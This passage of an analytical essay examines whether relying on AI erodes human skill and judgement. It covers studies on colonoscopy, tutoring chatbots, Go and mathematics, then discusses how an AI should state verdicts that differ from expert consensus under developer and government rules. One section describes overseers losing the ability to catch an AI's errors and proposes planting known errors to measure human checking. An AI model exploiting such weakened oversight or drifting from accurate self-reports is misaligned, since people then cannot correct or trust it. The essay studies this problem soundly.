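The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

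Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The later patients were also slightly younger, although the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also reports the objection that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

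The results with the AI switched on also raise doubts about whether only the doctors' unaided skill had changed. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. This difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if the patients or the workload had changed.

A newer study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth at least 5 millimetres across:

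| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the start and the end. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

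Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who are used to AI catching what they miss might look less carefully on a day without it, then recover once it has gone for good. Such a lapse of attention would still harm patients, but it would be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

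AI might even improve training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Spotting a growth on a video is also very different from deciding which of two minimum wage studies used the better method, because no laboratory test can check Dube's comparison the way one can confirm that a growth is an adenoma.

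### Learning from an AI that gives the answers

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school pupils. It took place in Turkey in 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with a chatbot like ChatGPT, some with a tutoring version designed to protect learning, and some without AI.

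Pupils with the ordinary chatbot got 48% better grades in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse grades when they later had to work alone. Pupils with the tutor did 127% better in practice, and its safeguards largely prevented the later harm. The pupils who did worse had relied too heavily on the chatbot during practice and learned less, rather than forgetting mathematics they already knew.

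Making AI more reliable may not reduce the damage it does to human skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), adults solved fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5. The researchers gave GPT-5 the solution to every problem, so it was about as reliable as an AI can be. They then took it away without warning and set three more problems. In the better controlled of two fraction experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone throughout. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

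How people used the AI seems to have mattered:

| Use of AI in the fraction experiment | Final problems solved without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Mostly asked for answers | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 76% |
| Had AI but didn't use it | 89% |
| Never had AI | 77% |

People chose how to use the AI, so those who ignored it may have been more motivated. The groups had done about equally well on an easy test beforehand, which makes a large difference in ability less likely but doesn't rule out a difference in effort. Liu and colleagues also found that people who had lost the AI skipped more problems, but in this fraction experiment the overall difference could have been due to chance.

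Each experiment took about 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately after the AI was removed, so we don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Participants also got the same pay however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to keep trying once the work got harder.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked a simulated AI for help more often when doing so cost less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. But their later skill depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

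Programming provides some evidence of how using AI affects people's ability to check its work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers work with an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code) and let some of them use AI. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding bugs, especially if they had used the AI passively. Programmers need these skills to catch an AI's mistakes. But the programmers were learning something new, so the experiment doesn't show that experienced programmers forget how to find bugs.

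### Judging what to believe

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) comes closest to testing what deference does to people's beliefs. Over several weeks, participants judged whether claims were true, with and without an AI's help. They were 21 percentage points more accurate with the AI. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new claims judged immediately after using it had fallen by 15.3 points, mainly because they had become worse at recognising false ones.

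The participants' accuracy before they talked to the AI in each session did not change significantly. If they had lost the skill of judging claims, they should have started later sessions with lower scores. It looks more as if they relaxed after talking to a source they trusted and became alert again by the next session, much as the Polish doctors may have relaxed between days with AI. Weeks of conversation with an AI that argued well against false claims also didn't teach the participants to recognise such claims by themselves.

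The researchers knew which claims were false. Nobody has measured how years of deferring to AI would affect a person's judgement of a dispute whose answer isn't known, such as the one over the minimum wage. Researchers couldn't score the person's conclusions, but they could test whether the person can find a flaw planted in a study or explain why the two sides get different results.

These experiments also provide little evidence about epistemic neutrality. They mostly compared AI help with no help, or one kind of help with another. None tested whether people who read a balanced account keep more of their skill than people who read a verdict with reasons. A balanced account could fail to protect skill if people only skim it.

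### What Go and chess players learned from machines

In some games, people got better after machines surpassed them. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a superhuman program to rate more than 5.8 million of professional players' moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves tended to be good.

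Some of the improvement may come from memorising the openings the programs play most often, which a player can do without understanding why the moves work. The increase in new moves suggests that players also learned something more general, though it can't show how well they understood it.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to teach people chess ideas that only a machine had. The researchers extracted concepts from inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself without studying human games, and found positions that illustrate them. Four grandmasters, players with the highest title in chess, got better at solving these positions. Four people are too few to say how well the method works in general, and solving selected positions isn't the same as winning more games. Still, the result shows that the best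 humans may be able to learn things that none of them knew.

These games offer unusually good conditions for learning. A player can ask the program about any position, try a different move and see within seconds how it changes the chance of winning. She can do this thousands of times. She also has a strong motive to practise, because she can't use the program in tournaments.

An economist has few of these advantages. American states raise their minimum wage only occasionally, nobody can go back and see what would have happened without an increase, and the data take years to arrive. She can also use AI at work whenever she likes. People may therefore learn much less from superhuman AI economists than they have from superhuman Go programs, unless somebody arranges for them to practise and get feedback.

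### Mathematics when AI solves the problems

In mathematics, a machine-checked proof can remove nearly all doubt about an AI's answer, so mathematicians can ask what they would lose by relying on answers that are true. In September 2026, Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The 25 signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

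This view of mathematics predates current AI. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, wrote in 1994 that "what we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026). Peter Scholze says much the same in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, which is about a declaration on AI that mathematicians drew up in 2026.

Solving a famous mathematical problem used to be a good proxy for advancing mathematicians' understanding, because the solver usually had to find new methods or connect subjects that had seemed unrelated, and others could then use those ideas. An AI might produce a correct proof that nobody learns much from. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, discusses Tao's comparison of AI to a helicopter that takes mathematicians straight to their destination. They miss the journey, including the dead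 ends, on which they would have learned their way around the subject.

The comparison is a good one, but people can also explore after they land. A mathematician who studies an AI's proof may learn a method she would never have found by herself, and have more time to work out where else it applies. This depends on whether mathematicians still have reasons to study a problem once someone has announced the answer. If universities give jobs and prizes mainly for new results, a researcher who spends a year making an AI's proof understandable could damage her career.

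The mathematicians' argument applies only partly to the minimum wage. Most people who ask how many jobs a rise will eliminate want the number for a practical purpose, such as voting or planning a business, whereas mathematicians often want to know why something is true even when the result has no use. Labour economists are closer to the mathematicians, because part of their job is to explain how labour markets work.

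### Whether an AI can explain its answers

If understanding is the goal, an AI could help by explaining what it finds. There is some evidence that people learn from AI explanations. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who got ChatGPT's worked help on mathematics problems improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Their gains did not differ significantly from those of people who got help written by human tutors. Current models are far more capable than the one in that experiment, but not necessarily better teachers.

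The way an AI explains its answer can also affect what people learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI recommended physical exercises. People later made better choices on their own when the AI had contrasted its recommendation with an alternative than when it had explained only the recommendation. An AI discussing the minimum wage could tell a reader why it expects small job losses and why the restaurant studies that worry her don't change its estimate much.

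Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that the reasoning a chatbot displays can encourage people to defer because it looks like human thought, even though it may not be how the chatbot reached its answer. They cite research in which even a random explanation made people trust an AI more. They therefore recommend discouraging people from asking models for the reasons behind their outputs.

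That recommendation goes too far, because a reader can learn from an argument even if the chatbot didn't use it to reach its verdict. But Lack and colleagues are right that an explanation can make people feel they understand when they don't. A better test is whether the reader can apply the explanation to a new case without the chatbot.

### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three ways in which scientists who trust AI could overestimate their own understanding:

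| Illusion | False belief | Example on the minimum wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanatory depth | We understand this more deeply than we do | An economist can repeat the AI's summary but can't say why restaurants would keep their staff |
| Exploratory breadth | We are testing every hypothesis that could be tested | Economists test what AI can find in payroll data and forget to interview employers |
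| Objectivity | The AI has no point of view, or represents all of them | Economists treat the AI's idea of a "small" job loss as neutral |

They argue that more sophisticated models won't solve the problem, because it comes from how people trust AI as well as from the AI's mistakes. This argument is most convincing for explanatory depth, since people have less reason to test their own understanding when the AI's answer is nearly always right. It is less convincing for exploratory breadth, because a better AI might suggest interviewing employers when the economists had not thought of it, although they would still have to listen to it.

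Messeri and Crockett warn about what could happen but do not measure how often it does. Their warning also applies to neutral answers. Someone who reads two tidy paragraphs about the minimum wage may believe that she has seen the whole debate, that she understands it, and that whoever chose the studies had no point of view. If the AI gave a verdict, she would at least know it had taken a position she could question.

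### Belief offloading and calibration debt

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* is about beliefs that people take from an AI and then live by. People have always stored information outside their heads, for example by saving a phone number. Belief offloading goes further, because the person uses the AI to form, keep or revise a belief that guides what she does. The paper sets three conditions:

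1. She adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI told her.
2. She reasons from it or acts on it.
3. It lasts, and continues to guide her in other situations.

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about the minimum wage, concludes that raising it causes only small job losses, and votes for a rise. A year later she has forgotten the chatbot, but she now assumes that most warnings about labour laws are exaggerated. The paper calls this spread to related beliefs a cascade. She may think of all these beliefs as her own, although she would not have formed them without the chatbot.

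None of the conditions is about whether the belief is true or whether the source deserved trust. A patient who believes a good doctor could meet all three, at least on a natural reading. The paper's reply is that an AI creates and frames a belief, whereas ordinary testimony passes on one that somebody already holds. But newspaper columnists also choose how to frame what they report, so the difference is probably one of degree.

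The more serious problem is that people can keep believing what an AI told them after the evidence has changed. Suppose a new study leads the AI to lower its estimate of the chance of small job losses from 80% to 50%. Someone who understood the reasons for the original estimate might see that the study undermines them. The voter remembers only the conclusion, so she has no reason to ask again. A more reliable AI would correct its estimate sooner, but people who don't ask again would still rely on the old one.

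People's reliance on AI can also grow faster than the evidence justifies. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on an AI and how much they have independent reason to rely on it. The gap grows when people rely on an AI because it is fast, fluent and convenient instead of checking what it says.

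Suppose a user checks 20 of an AI's answers, finds them all correct, and stops checking. An AI that is right 95% of the time would have a 36% chance of passing this test, and one that is right 90% of the time would have a 12% chance. Twenty correct answers are therefore good evidence that the AI isn't terrible, but they can't show that it is almost never wrong.

On disputed questions, no event exposes the AI's errors, so a user's trust can grow even though she has learned nothing about how often its answers are right. Kasneci and Kasneci treat this growing reliance as a debt, but they present the idea as a framework and do not measure the debt's size. Growing reliance is not a debt if tests show that the AI has become more reliable.

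### Checking an AI with skills that may be fading

To know whether an AI still deserves deference, somebody has to be able to find its mistakes. If deference weakens that ability, people could become unable to tell when they should stop deferring. Kasneci and Kasneci describe failures of this kind, which weaken the people and institutions that would have caught them. Schliesser expects checking to become more expensive as AI takes over the easier problems and fewer people know the surrounding subject matter, and he concludes that genuine experts will become more valuable.

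A group of economists who check an AI's analyses could get into trouble even while the AI improves. Suppose it halves its error rate over ten years, but the economists, who now do little analysis of their own, catch only half as large a share of its errors:

| | At first | Ten years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's errors per 100 analyses | 5 | 2.5 |
| Share of errors the economists catch | 80% | 40% |
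| Errors they find | 4 | 1 |
| Errors they miss | 1 | 1.5 |

The economists now miss more errors than before. They also find only a quarter as many, so their records make it look as if fewer errors are getting through and the AI is four times as reliable, when it is only twice as reliable. Their employer might take this apparent improvement as a reason to check even less.

A partial solution is to secretly add known errors to the AI's analyses and count how many the economists find. If they catch 40% of the planted errors and one real error per 100 analyses, there are probably about 2.5 real errors per 100 analyses. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. It would work well for mistakes such as dividing by the wrong population figure, but badly for the choice between two defensible methods, because economists don't agree on which choice is the mistake.

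The circularity is therefore worst on the questions that are hardest to settle. It is less of a problem for an AI's employment forecasts, because people could still check them against official figures even if every economist had forgotten how to forecast employment.

### Protecting human knowledge and practice

Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked. Libraries, universities and similar institutions would maintain them. People and AI systems could compare new claims with these collections, even if AI came to write much of the text on the internet.

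This is a sensible way to protect the record, but it doesn't protect anyone's skill. A sanctuary could hold every study of the minimum wage and still be of little use if nobody could judge them. Its curators would also have to decide what belongs in it. If they selected studies by Dube and Zipperer's rule, for example, the collection would reflect one side's choice.

Keeping people in practice requires a different kind of protection, which is regular work without AI. *AI as Teammate* (2026), about medical training, says that restoring the practice AI displaced is in principle a straightforward remedy for a fading skill. The Decoder reports that after the Polish colonoscopy study, experts called for doctors to work regularly without AI. Some people already protect their own practice. Scholze, for example, says in a statement quoted by The Next Web that he thinks about his mathematical ideas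 without AI.

Practising without AI makes results worse when the AI is better. With AI, the less experienced Norwegian doctors found growths in 39.5% of patients, compared with 31.9% without it. If they did a fifth of their colonoscopies without AI to stay in practice, they would find growths in about 1.5 fewer patients out of every 100. Hospitals could avoid most of that loss by having doctors practise on recorded examinations whose results are already known.

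Economists can practise without harming anyone. They could write down their own estimate and reasoning before looking at an AI's answer. To learn from this they also need feedback, which they rarely get on questions like the minimum wage. But they could forecast the results of randomised trials before publication, as Vivalt had AI models do, and compare their forecasts with both the AI's and the actual results. They would then have something like what Go players have, a strong opponent and a reliable way to check their answers, although skill at forecasting trials might not fully carry over to policies that nobody can randomise.

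Not everyone needs this kind of practice. Most people have never learned to assess studies of the minimum wage, so deferring to an AI can't take that skill away from them. To catch errors, enough specialists need to keep the skill, work in separate institutions, and be paid to disagree with the AI when they have good reasons. Schools have a broader task, because children who let an AI do their reasoning may never learn to reason well about anything.

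Making every chatbot neutral would be a poor way to provide this practice, because a restaurant owner who spends two minutes reading a balanced account gets very little of it. She would get more from an AI that followed Tsai and Ku's principle and asked for her own estimate before giving its verdict.

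## What a more reliable AI should say when experts agree or disagree with it

Even if people should believe an AI's verdict on the minimum wage, that doesn't mean the AI should volunteer it. Someone who has already heard the verdict only has to decide whether to believe it herself, but a chatbot that volunteers it is speaking to millions of people.

People, too, can be right to withhold a reliable forecast. If the head of a central bank privately expects a recession, anyone who found out would have good reason to expect one too. But she may still be right to keep quiet, because an announcement could make firms stop hiring and help cause the recession. An AI that told every restaurant owner in a state to expect staff cuts after a minimum wage rise could also cause some of those cuts. A single owner can take the forecast as given, but whoever decides what the chatbot tells all the owners has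 to consider how they will react.

A hearer's chance of being wrong doesn't depend on how many other people rely on the same AI, but the AI also has to consider that one mistake could mislead millions of people at once and leave few who could correct them.

We therefore need another premise to get from "people should believe the AI" to "the AI should volunteer its verdict." The simplest one, that a speaker should state whatever her hearers would be right to believe, fails for the central banker and for a doctor whose patient doesn't want to hear the prognosis. A more defensible premise is that a speaker should state a verdict if her hearers want it, if telling everyone in their position would make people's beliefs more accurate in the long run, and if nothing more important counts against it. Greater reliability makes the AI more likely to meet the second condition but doesn't guarantee it,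 and has little to do with the other two.

What people ask usually shows what they want. Someone who asks whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment wants an answer, while someone who asks what economists disagree about wants to know the positions. A restaurant owner who asks for help with next week's staff rota wants neither, and would find even a correct verdict on labour policy annoying.

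*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. It suggests that an AI imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best reply to all of them, because its replies are more like policies than individual choices. For a question about the minimum wage, the 1,000 might include business owners planning next year's hiring, voters, students writing essays, and a few economists.

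The best reply also depends on what the experts think. In three of the four situations below, nearly all economists agree about a moderate rise in the minimum wage, which in reality they don't:

| Situation | What economists expect | AI's estimate of the chance that job losses are small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the public is divided | Nearly all expect small losses | 95% |
| Experts are divided | Some expect small losses, others larger ones | 80% |
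| The AI rejects the consensus and can show why | Nearly all expect small losses | 10% |
| The AI rejects the consensus and can't show why | Nearly all expect small losses | 10% |

In each situation, the AI could give only a balanced account, or give one and add a verdict if asked. It could also give a verdict straight away, with a probability, its reasons, and a note on how far experts disagree.

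### When only the public is divided

A balanced account works badly when half the public expects large job losses and almost no economist does. Giving both views equal space would suggest that economists are split. The AI could add that nearly all economists are on one side, but most readers would take that as the answer, so the account would not be neutral in practice.

Waiting to be asked isn't much better, because people who are confident in a mistaken view have little reason to ask for another opinion. The best of the three replies is to give a verdict and explain it. This also requires little trust in the AI, which is mostly reporting what economists have found.

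When the AI agrees with economists, it shouldn't present its agreement as extra evidence, since it may have learned the answer from their papers. It should base its argument on the evidence in those papers instead.

A developer may worry that if the AI states its conclusion plainly, sceptical users will switch to a chatbot that flatters them. This could happen, and it is a good reason for the AI to present the sceptics' best argument fairly and answer it patiently. But if the AI hides what economists think to keep those users, they will be no better informed than if they had left.

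### When experts are divided

The case for neutrality is stronger when experts are split, as they are on the minimum wage. A balanced account gives readers an accurate picture of the field, and nobody has measured how often an AI is right on questions like this.

The further the AI's estimate is from 50%, the more a reader loses by not hearing it. If she gives each side a 50% chance, her expected Brier score is 0.25. Adopting a well-calibrated estimate of 80% improves it to 0.16, but adopting one of 55% improves it only to 0.2475, so she loses little if an AI that barely leans withholds its verdict.

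People who are already sure have more to gain from a verdict near 50%. Suppose the AI's well-calibrated estimate is a 55% chance of small losses, but a reader is 90% confident that losses are large. Her expected Brier score is 0.45, and she could cut it almost in half by adopting the AI's estimate. A balanced account might also make her less confident, but she could easily read it as confirming that many economists agree with her.

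When someone asks whether the minimum wage reduces employment, then, an explained verdict is usually better than a balanced account alone, as long as it makes the disagreement obvious:

> Economists disagree about this. I think there's about an 80% chance that job losses are small, mainly because most published studies suggest they are. The best evidence against this is a recent reanalysis that finds clearer losses. Nobody has been able to test how accurate I am on this kind of question, so the 80% is only a rough estimate.

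When someone asks only for the arguments on each side, the AI should give them and offer to share its estimate. This also suits an economist who wants to form her own view before joining a panel.

### When the AI can show why the consensus is wrong

Suppose an AI discovers that the payroll records used in almost every study keep counting restaurant workers for a year after their employer closes. Without this error, the studies would show that a moderate minimum wage rise reduces restaurant employment by 5% instead of 1%. Any economist who has the records can confirm this in a day.

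A balanced account fails when experts share a mistake, because they have no disagreement to report. If the AI reports only positions that experts hold, it will present the consensus and omit the best evidence against it. A verdict on request would also reach few people, since most wouldn't know to ask about a mistake that nobody has noticed. With an explained verdict, the AI would describe the consensus, point out the error and tell people how to check it. Economists could then judge the objection without trusting the AI.

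It might still be better for the AI to tell economists about a possible error before telling everyone. An AI that searches many fields for mistakes will probably raise some false alarms. If only three in ten of its objections hold up, specialists could discard most of the other seven before a chatbot repeats them to millions of people. In the meantime, the chatbot could tell anyone who asks about the minimum wage that economists expect small job losses, but that it has found a possible error in the data that nobody has checked yet.

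This delay shouldn't last indefinitely. Economists might ignore the objection because they are busy, or because it threatens their own published work. If nobody has found anything wrong with it after months, the public has as much right to hear it as if a graduate student had discovered the error.

### When the AI cannot show why

Now suppose the AI rejects the consensus because of a pattern across thousands of datasets that no economist can follow. It might still deserve to be believed, since an AI that is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions will usually be right when it contradicts a consensus that is right on 85%. But the 95% comes from questions that people could check, and nobody knows how accurate the AI is on questions like this one. If it is right on only 80% of them, and its errors are independent of the economists', it is right in 41% of their disagreements, and people should side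 with the economists.

Volunteering this verdict to everyone would be hard to justify. Economists couldn't test the reasoning behind it, and if it was wrong, the people who believed it might never find out.

However, a reply that gives only the consensus could mislead people too. If a chatbot reports that economists expect small losses and adds nothing, most readers will assume that it has reached a similar conclusion. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to keep its opinions to itself, but they don't want it to create false impressions through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". An AI can meet both standards by admitting that its estimate differs and giving the figure on request:

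> Nearly all economists expect small job losses. My estimate is different, but I can't give you reasons an economist could check, and nobody has tested my accuracy on questions like this. I can tell you the estimate if you'd like.

Some readers will ask, and some will believe the answer. But they will know they are relying on the AI alone, against nearly all the experts.

Developers could help people judge an AI's unexplained verdicts by keeping a separate record of its disagreements with experts. For example, whenever its forecast of next year's employment contradicted the consensus, the developer could publish both forecasts and later compare them with the official figures. If the AI was right in 38 of 50 such cases, its accuracy in these disagreements would be 76%, with a margin of error of about 12 points. People would learn more from this figure than from the AI's overall accuracy, which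 may come mostly from easy questions that everyone agrees on. A good forecasting record would still be only indirect evidence that the AI is right about causes.

### What developers have written

In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to try to represent several perspectives on political and social topics where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Because this rule depends on consensus, an AI that knew better than a divided profession would still have to describe both camps. But the rule doesn't stop it from adding its own estimate, and other parts of the constitution encourage it to. Claude should state its uncertainty accurately even when this conflicts with "official scientific or government bodies", and should disagree with experts when it has good reason. Under the constitution, giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy is also a failure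 of honesty.

It is less clear whether Claude may volunteer an estimate. Askell and colleagues want it to avoid volunteering political opinions, but they don't specify whether a factual claim about a politically disputed subject counts as one. The most natural reading is that when experts are divided, Claude should give a balanced account by default and a verdict if asked.

Their main reason for this caution is that Claude talks to so many people. Nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This concern grows as AI becomes more reliable, because more people will believe it.

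Askell and colleagues also accept that people can reasonably depend on an AI, as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if their trust responds to how reliable it is. Strict neutrality would make this harder, because a chatbot that never gives verdicts has no public record of being right or wrong for users to base their trust on.

OpenAI sets out its rules in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. The company also promises never to use its own hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes an earlier version of the Model Spec that defines objectivity as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing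 an editorial stance".

Read strictly, that wording would be more restrictive than Anthropic's for an AI that knew better than the experts. The AI would report what reliable sources conclude, and its own conclusion might count as an editorial stance. If it discovered the error in the payroll records, it would have no source to cite except itself. A looser reading is also possible, because OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* says a model is biased when it presents political opinions as its own, and an error in payroll records isn't a political opinion.

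OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. An update on 18 August clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and adds a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). A rule about premises already requires an AI to judge some factual claims. If a user asks why minimum wages always destroy jobs, the AI has to judge whether the evidence supports "always" before it can decide whether to correct her.

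OpenAI also explains that more capable models will still need written rules because intelligence can't settle which trade-offs between values to make, though it can often replace detailed rules in subjects with objective measures of success, such as mathematics. This is a good reason to keep an AI neutral about whether to raise the minimum wage, but a weaker reason to keep it neutral about how many jobs a rise would eliminate, since that question has a correct answer, even though nobody can look it up.

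### The US government's rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on language models that federal agencies buy, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order requires models to be "truth-seeking", which means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also requires "ideological neutrality", which means developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

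The order doesn't mention expert consensus. As worded, it would let an AI that knew better tell a federal official that economists were wrong about the minimum wage, as long as the AI was open about its uncertainty. The order therefore restricts such an AI less than a rule that limits it to describing experts' views.

In practice it could be more restrictive. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to write both requirements into their contracts and give staff a way to report answers that violate them. Agencies may also ask how a developer has instructed its model to respond when reliable information conflicts. A company that refuses to correct violations can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

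But agencies have no list of correct answers to disputed questions. An official who accepts the consensus might report a correct answer as untruthful, which would give the company a financial reason to keep its model's answers close to what officials already believe. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows agencies putting the guidance into effect in May 2026. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

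The two requirements could also conflict. The order classes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology, including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. But how much unconscious bias affects hiring is partly an empirical question. If the evidence led an AI to conclude that the effect was large, truth-seeking would require it to say so when asked, and some officials might see that answer as ideological.

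### Whether chatbots return influence to experts

The philosopher Dan Williams argues that chatbots are undoing some of the effects of social media. He says social media is a democratising technology that moved power away from experts, while language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies his essay as *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, from March 2026.

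Williams's explanation is that social media rewards people for performing to an audience, and its algorithms often promote alarming or divisive posts. A chatbot can instead answer one person politely and address her particular reasons for doubt. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, Williams compares chatbots to the expert bureaus that the journalist Walter Lippmann imagined a century ago, but thinks chatbots deal better with sceptics because they don't condescend.

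The evidence for this is still thin. Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage of a decade* reports that Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and admits it rests mostly on his own experience with chatbots. Language Log discusses an article that offers some support from a large US election survey, but also cites reports of "AI psychosis" as a sign that chatbots can lead people away from reality.

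Even if Williams is right about current chatbots, his thesis depends on their answers matching those of experts. Experts gain influence when people adopt a chatbot's answers because those answers are also the experts' own. Suppose half of voters believe a chatbot's answer about the minimum wage, and that answer changes from small job losses to large ones. Many voters would change their minds even though no economist had, so the influence would belong to the AI and the company that trains it.

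Developers could preserve experts' influence by training chatbots to follow the consensus. But then people wouldn't benefit from an AI's greater reliability when the experts are wrong. If developers train chatbots to follow the evidence instead, experts will keep their influence only when the AI agrees with them or they can persuade people that it has made a mistake. Williams himself warns that expert opinion is often wrong and that chatbots might make people's views less diverse.

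In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) predicts that AI will weaken experts' authority. He opens with Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and answered critics by saying that he was a doctor and a scientist. Page and Williams could both be right, because a chatbot can spread a field's consensus while making it harder for any one expert to win an argument by citing credentials. If the AI also came to reject the consensus, a whole profession could have the same difficulty. Economists, for example, would have to persuade people with evidence they could explain.

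### Informing people and deciding for them

Being right about the minimum wage doesn't give an AI any authority to set it. The philosopher David Estlund makes this point about human experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone should rule because she knows best. In his view, political power needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, and they can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, even when some people do know more.

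Estlund's point doesn't count against an AI giving verdicts. An economist who tells a legislature that a $20 minimum wage would eliminate 3% of restaurant jobs is advising it, and so is an AI that does the same. Legislators can accept the figure and still vote for the increase because they think higher pay is worth the lost jobs.

An AI's advice can become a decision if a law makes the outcome depend on a fact. Suppose a state's minimum wage rises every January unless an official estimate shows that the rise would eliminate more than 2% of low-wage jobs. If an AI produces that estimate, it effectively decides whether the wage goes up. Estlund's argument applies directly here, so the AI's accuracy would not be enough to justify the arrangement. Legislators would have to authorise it, and people who lost out would need some way to challenge the estimate.

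In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that when citizens justify their most basic political arrangements to one another, they should appeal to the conclusions of science only where these are not controversial. This would exclude disputed economic theories, for example. On this view, an AI's verdict could be correct and still be the wrong kind of reason to offer, because many citizens saw no reason to accept it.

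Rawls applied this limit only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. An ordinary rise in the minimum wage probably falls outside these, although a constitutional right to a living wage might not. The limit also concerns the reasons citizens and officials give each other in public, so it doesn't prevent a chatbot from telling a voter its conclusions.

Where the limit does apply, it matters a great deal whether the AI can show its reasons. Once economists had confirmed the error in the payroll records, the corrected figure could become uncontroversial and legislators could rely on it. An unexplained verdict would remain controversial however accurate it was, unless the AI had a public record that nobody disputed. People accept weather forecasts without understanding the calculations because forecasters have such a record. The same could be true of an AI's forecasts of next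 year's employment, but no AI yet has a comparable record on questions of cause, such as the effects of the minimum wage.

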